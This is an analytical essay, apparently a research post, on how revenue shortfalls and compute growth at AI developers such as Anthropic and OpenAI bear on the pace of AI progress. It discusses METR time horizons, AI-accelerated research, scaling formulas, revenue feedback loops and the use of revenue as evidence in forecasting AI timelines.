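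A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. Under the rule, that takes R&D compute growth of about 14× a year. OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026. With better chips, its compute grew about 4.2×, which under the rule would double the time horizon every 6.5 months. Compute growth therefore accounts for a little over half of the growth in time horizon.

Anthropic's accounts suggest a larger role for compute. Its spending on compute that did not serve paying customers rose roughly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from about $1.3 billion (reconstructed from rounded ratios) to $6.5 billion. Because chips also improved, that spending bought about 7× as much computation, enough for a doubling time of 4.8 months. If Anthropic sets the pace, compute explains about three quarters of the growth.

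Measurement error probably doesn't explain the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results.

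Some of the speed-up could be temporary. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it by shifting compute from elsewhere. METR's latest figure does not yet show that slowdown.

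In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers a similar explanation for an earlier jump. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may have been about five times larger. An unusually large increase in training compute brings progress forward, but a developer can't repeat it every year without the revenue to pay for it.

The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works especially well because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not be as rapid in the rest of office work, which developers need for much of their future revenue.

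### When AI speeds up its own research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute, not the number of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more compute. If AI already does much of the research, a revenue shortfall might delay progress less than their rule suggests.

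The best evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the team's findings. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

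The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4× when METR included other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

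Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working. Her argument has three steps:

- If overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the difference, so they must improve about 2–3 times as fast.
- If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, a given speed-up in algorithms takes the square of that speed-up in work, or 4–9 times as much.
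- Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. These reports are weak evidence because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute. Counting that increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The fivefold rise in Anthropic's spending on compute for purposes other than serving customers makes this argument fairly convincing.

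Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With these exponents, halving R&D compute slows software progress by 27%. Offsetting that would take about 1.8 times as much labor, human or AI. If AI assistance is growing as quickly as Anthropic's staff believe, labor might grow that much in less than a year. But AI labor also runs on chips, so a developer short of money would have less AI labor too.

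The predicted effect of slower compute growth depends heavily on the assumption about labor. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, has compute growing 2.6× a year until 2029, then 2×, with growth gradually slowing to 1.25×. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. In the model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others, so automating half of the work doubles the effective human labor and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this effect and expected a compute slowdown to delay AI's ability to do even month-long tasks until 2033.

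### Cheap training runs and expensive research

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. He nonetheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

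*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as earlier training. Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

A training run of 10^26 operations is small by the standards of 2026. By Nesov's estimates, a gigawatt of compute could complete it in under three days, at a cost of about $90 million. Anthropic spent around 70 times as much in six months on compute that did not serve paying customers. It could still afford such a run after a severe revenue shortfall. The shortfall would instead reduce the experiments Anthropic runs to learn how to get so much out of 10^26 operations.

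Kaplan's account therefore fits the rule better than it first seems. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms can contribute most of the progress and still depend on compute, because developing them takes experiments that use compute. Their data imply that algorithms improved about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

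Some algorithmic improvements also work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% of compute-equivalent effort in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A developer that had to train smaller models would lose some of these gains too. Davidson thinks the effect is small when progress is measured every few months, as AI companies probably do.

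How much would a large cut slow research? In simulations with a model from the AI Futures Project, cutting R&D compute to a tenth and holding it there slowed progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5× to 8×. The comparison is with compute frozen at its full level. Progress at first falls to a tenth, because the developer trains its models at a tenth of the old rate. It then partly recovers, because the developer keeps finding better algorithms that make each operation worth more. In the long run, the equations reduce to:

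slowdown = k^((z + β) ÷ (1 + β))

Here k is the size of the cut, z is the exponent on compute in software progress, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The next table uses Greenblatt's 0.45 for z and the range of β in METR's simpler model.

| Cut in R&D compute | Slowdown if β = 0.3 | Slowdown if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| To a half | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| To a tenth | 3.8× | 5.3× |

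A slowdown of this size causes a long delay only if the milestone is far away. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers limit research aimed at making AI more capable to 15% of their compute. In their example, a developer starts at 64%, so the limit would cut this research by about three quarters. They estimate that imposing the limit in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by only about a year. Few plausible revenue shortfalls would cut research that much so soon.

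### The loop from capability to revenue to compute

Compute also depends on capability. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps produce the next model. An unexpected gain or shortfall at any point in this loop can therefore grow with each cycle.

Suppose compute turns out 10% lower than planned, and the weaker models that result lower revenue by 5%. The developer then buys 5% less compute, which lowers revenue by another 2.5%, and so on. The total reduction in compute approaches:

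10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%

The 0.5 is the fraction of a surprise that remains after each pass through the loop. Recent growth gives a rough upper estimate of this fraction. Between March 2025 and autumn 2026, the longest time horizon rose from about one hour to 27 hours, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose about 15-fold. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, a 1% longer time horizon brings in about 0.8% more revenue. Multiplying by 0.89, the link from compute to time horizon, gives a fraction of about 0.7, and the 10% surprise would grow to about 36%. If the spread of existing AI caused half of the revenue growth, the fraction is about 0.36 and the surprise grows to 16%.

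Most of this growth would come late. The developer has to train the weaker model, sell it, revise its orders and wait for the data centers, so one cycle could easily take two years. A forecast for 2028 needs to include the first cycle and perhaps part of the second.

Anthropic's unexpectedly strong sales over the year, for example, led to large new compute contracts. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn were a milder, negative surprise.

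A developer with twice the expected revenue may not be able to buy twice the compute, because chips and power are limited. The effect of a revenue shortfall is also softened at first. In Amodei's illustrative accounts, weak demand initially leaves a developer with more compute for research. A shortfall could therefore slightly speed up progress in its first year and slow it later, when the developer signs smaller contracts or runs out of money.

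The effect on AI timelines also depends on whether the whole industry falls short or only one developer does. If customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic can rent the compute that OpenAI no longer needs, and the world's best model may arrive no later. An industry-wide shortfall leaves every developer with less money for its next compute order.

### Revenue as evidence about timelines

Revenue is also evidence of how capable AI already is. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added revenue to its model for predicting an "automated coder", which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

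The model relates the leading developer's annualized revenue to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising about 15 points a year. The forecaster extends that relationship, then guesses the leading developer's annualized revenue when it first has an automated coder. Because the model links revenue to capability rather than to the date, it can allow for slower growth in compute or faster research. The group expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a median of 5–7× a year instead of 10×.

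It also predicts the same milestone from time horizons and from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. For one of its forecasters, all three methods gave nearly the same date. In a separate comparison with *AI 2027*, events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Another forecaster was more cautious, giving it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

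The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it seems because the same person chose the inputs for all of them. The group gives most weight to coding uplift because the uplift an automated coder would provide is much clearer than the revenue it would bring in.

The required revenue matters less when growth is fast. The next table shows how long Anthropic would take to reach three illustrative revenue levels from its October 2026 run rate of $81 billion.

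| Revenue growth per year | $300 billion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 6× | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 2.4× | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 4.1 years |

A tenfold disagreement about the required revenue moves the forecast date by one year if revenue grows 10× a year, but by more than two and a half years if it grows 2.4× a year, Anthropic's annualized pace over the three months to October. Slower revenue growth therefore makes the forecast date both later and less certain.

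The main objection to forecasting AI timelines from revenue is that price competition can hold revenue down while capability rises, so revenue might stay flat in the year that AI takes over most coding. A developer could also earn less while its AI improved faster if it kept its best model for its own research or moved chips from customers to experiments. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its revenue method leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers.

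What a shortfall says about timelines therefore depends on its cause.

| Cause of a shortfall | Later R&D compute across the industry | Evidence of slower AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve less than expected | Lower | Strong |
| Businesses adopt AI slowly | Lower | Weak |
| Developers cut prices to compete | Lower, unless usage rises enough | Almost none |
| Customers switch to a rival | About the same | Almost none |
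| A developer moves chips from customers to research | Higher at first | None |

Suppose a forecaster gives an automated coder by 2028 a 50% chance, and then revenue falls short of expectations. If such a shortfall is half as likely when the automated coder is on schedule as when it isn't, the forecaster should lower the probability to 33%. If price competition could easily cause the same shortfall, the shortfall might be three quarters as likely when the coder is on schedule, and the probability should fall only to 43%.

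High revenue is harder to explain away, because customers seldom keep paying for work that AI can't do, and this gives it an advantage over benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap persists, AI could complete month-long tasks on METR's tests well before customers will pay it to do tasks that long.

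Data on prices and usage would help distinguish the explanations. If revenue is flat because prices halved while usage doubled, the shortfall threatens the developer's compute budget but is not evidence that its models have stopped improving. If prices and usage are both flat, weak models or slow adoption are more likely causes, and a forecaster has more reason to push timelines back.
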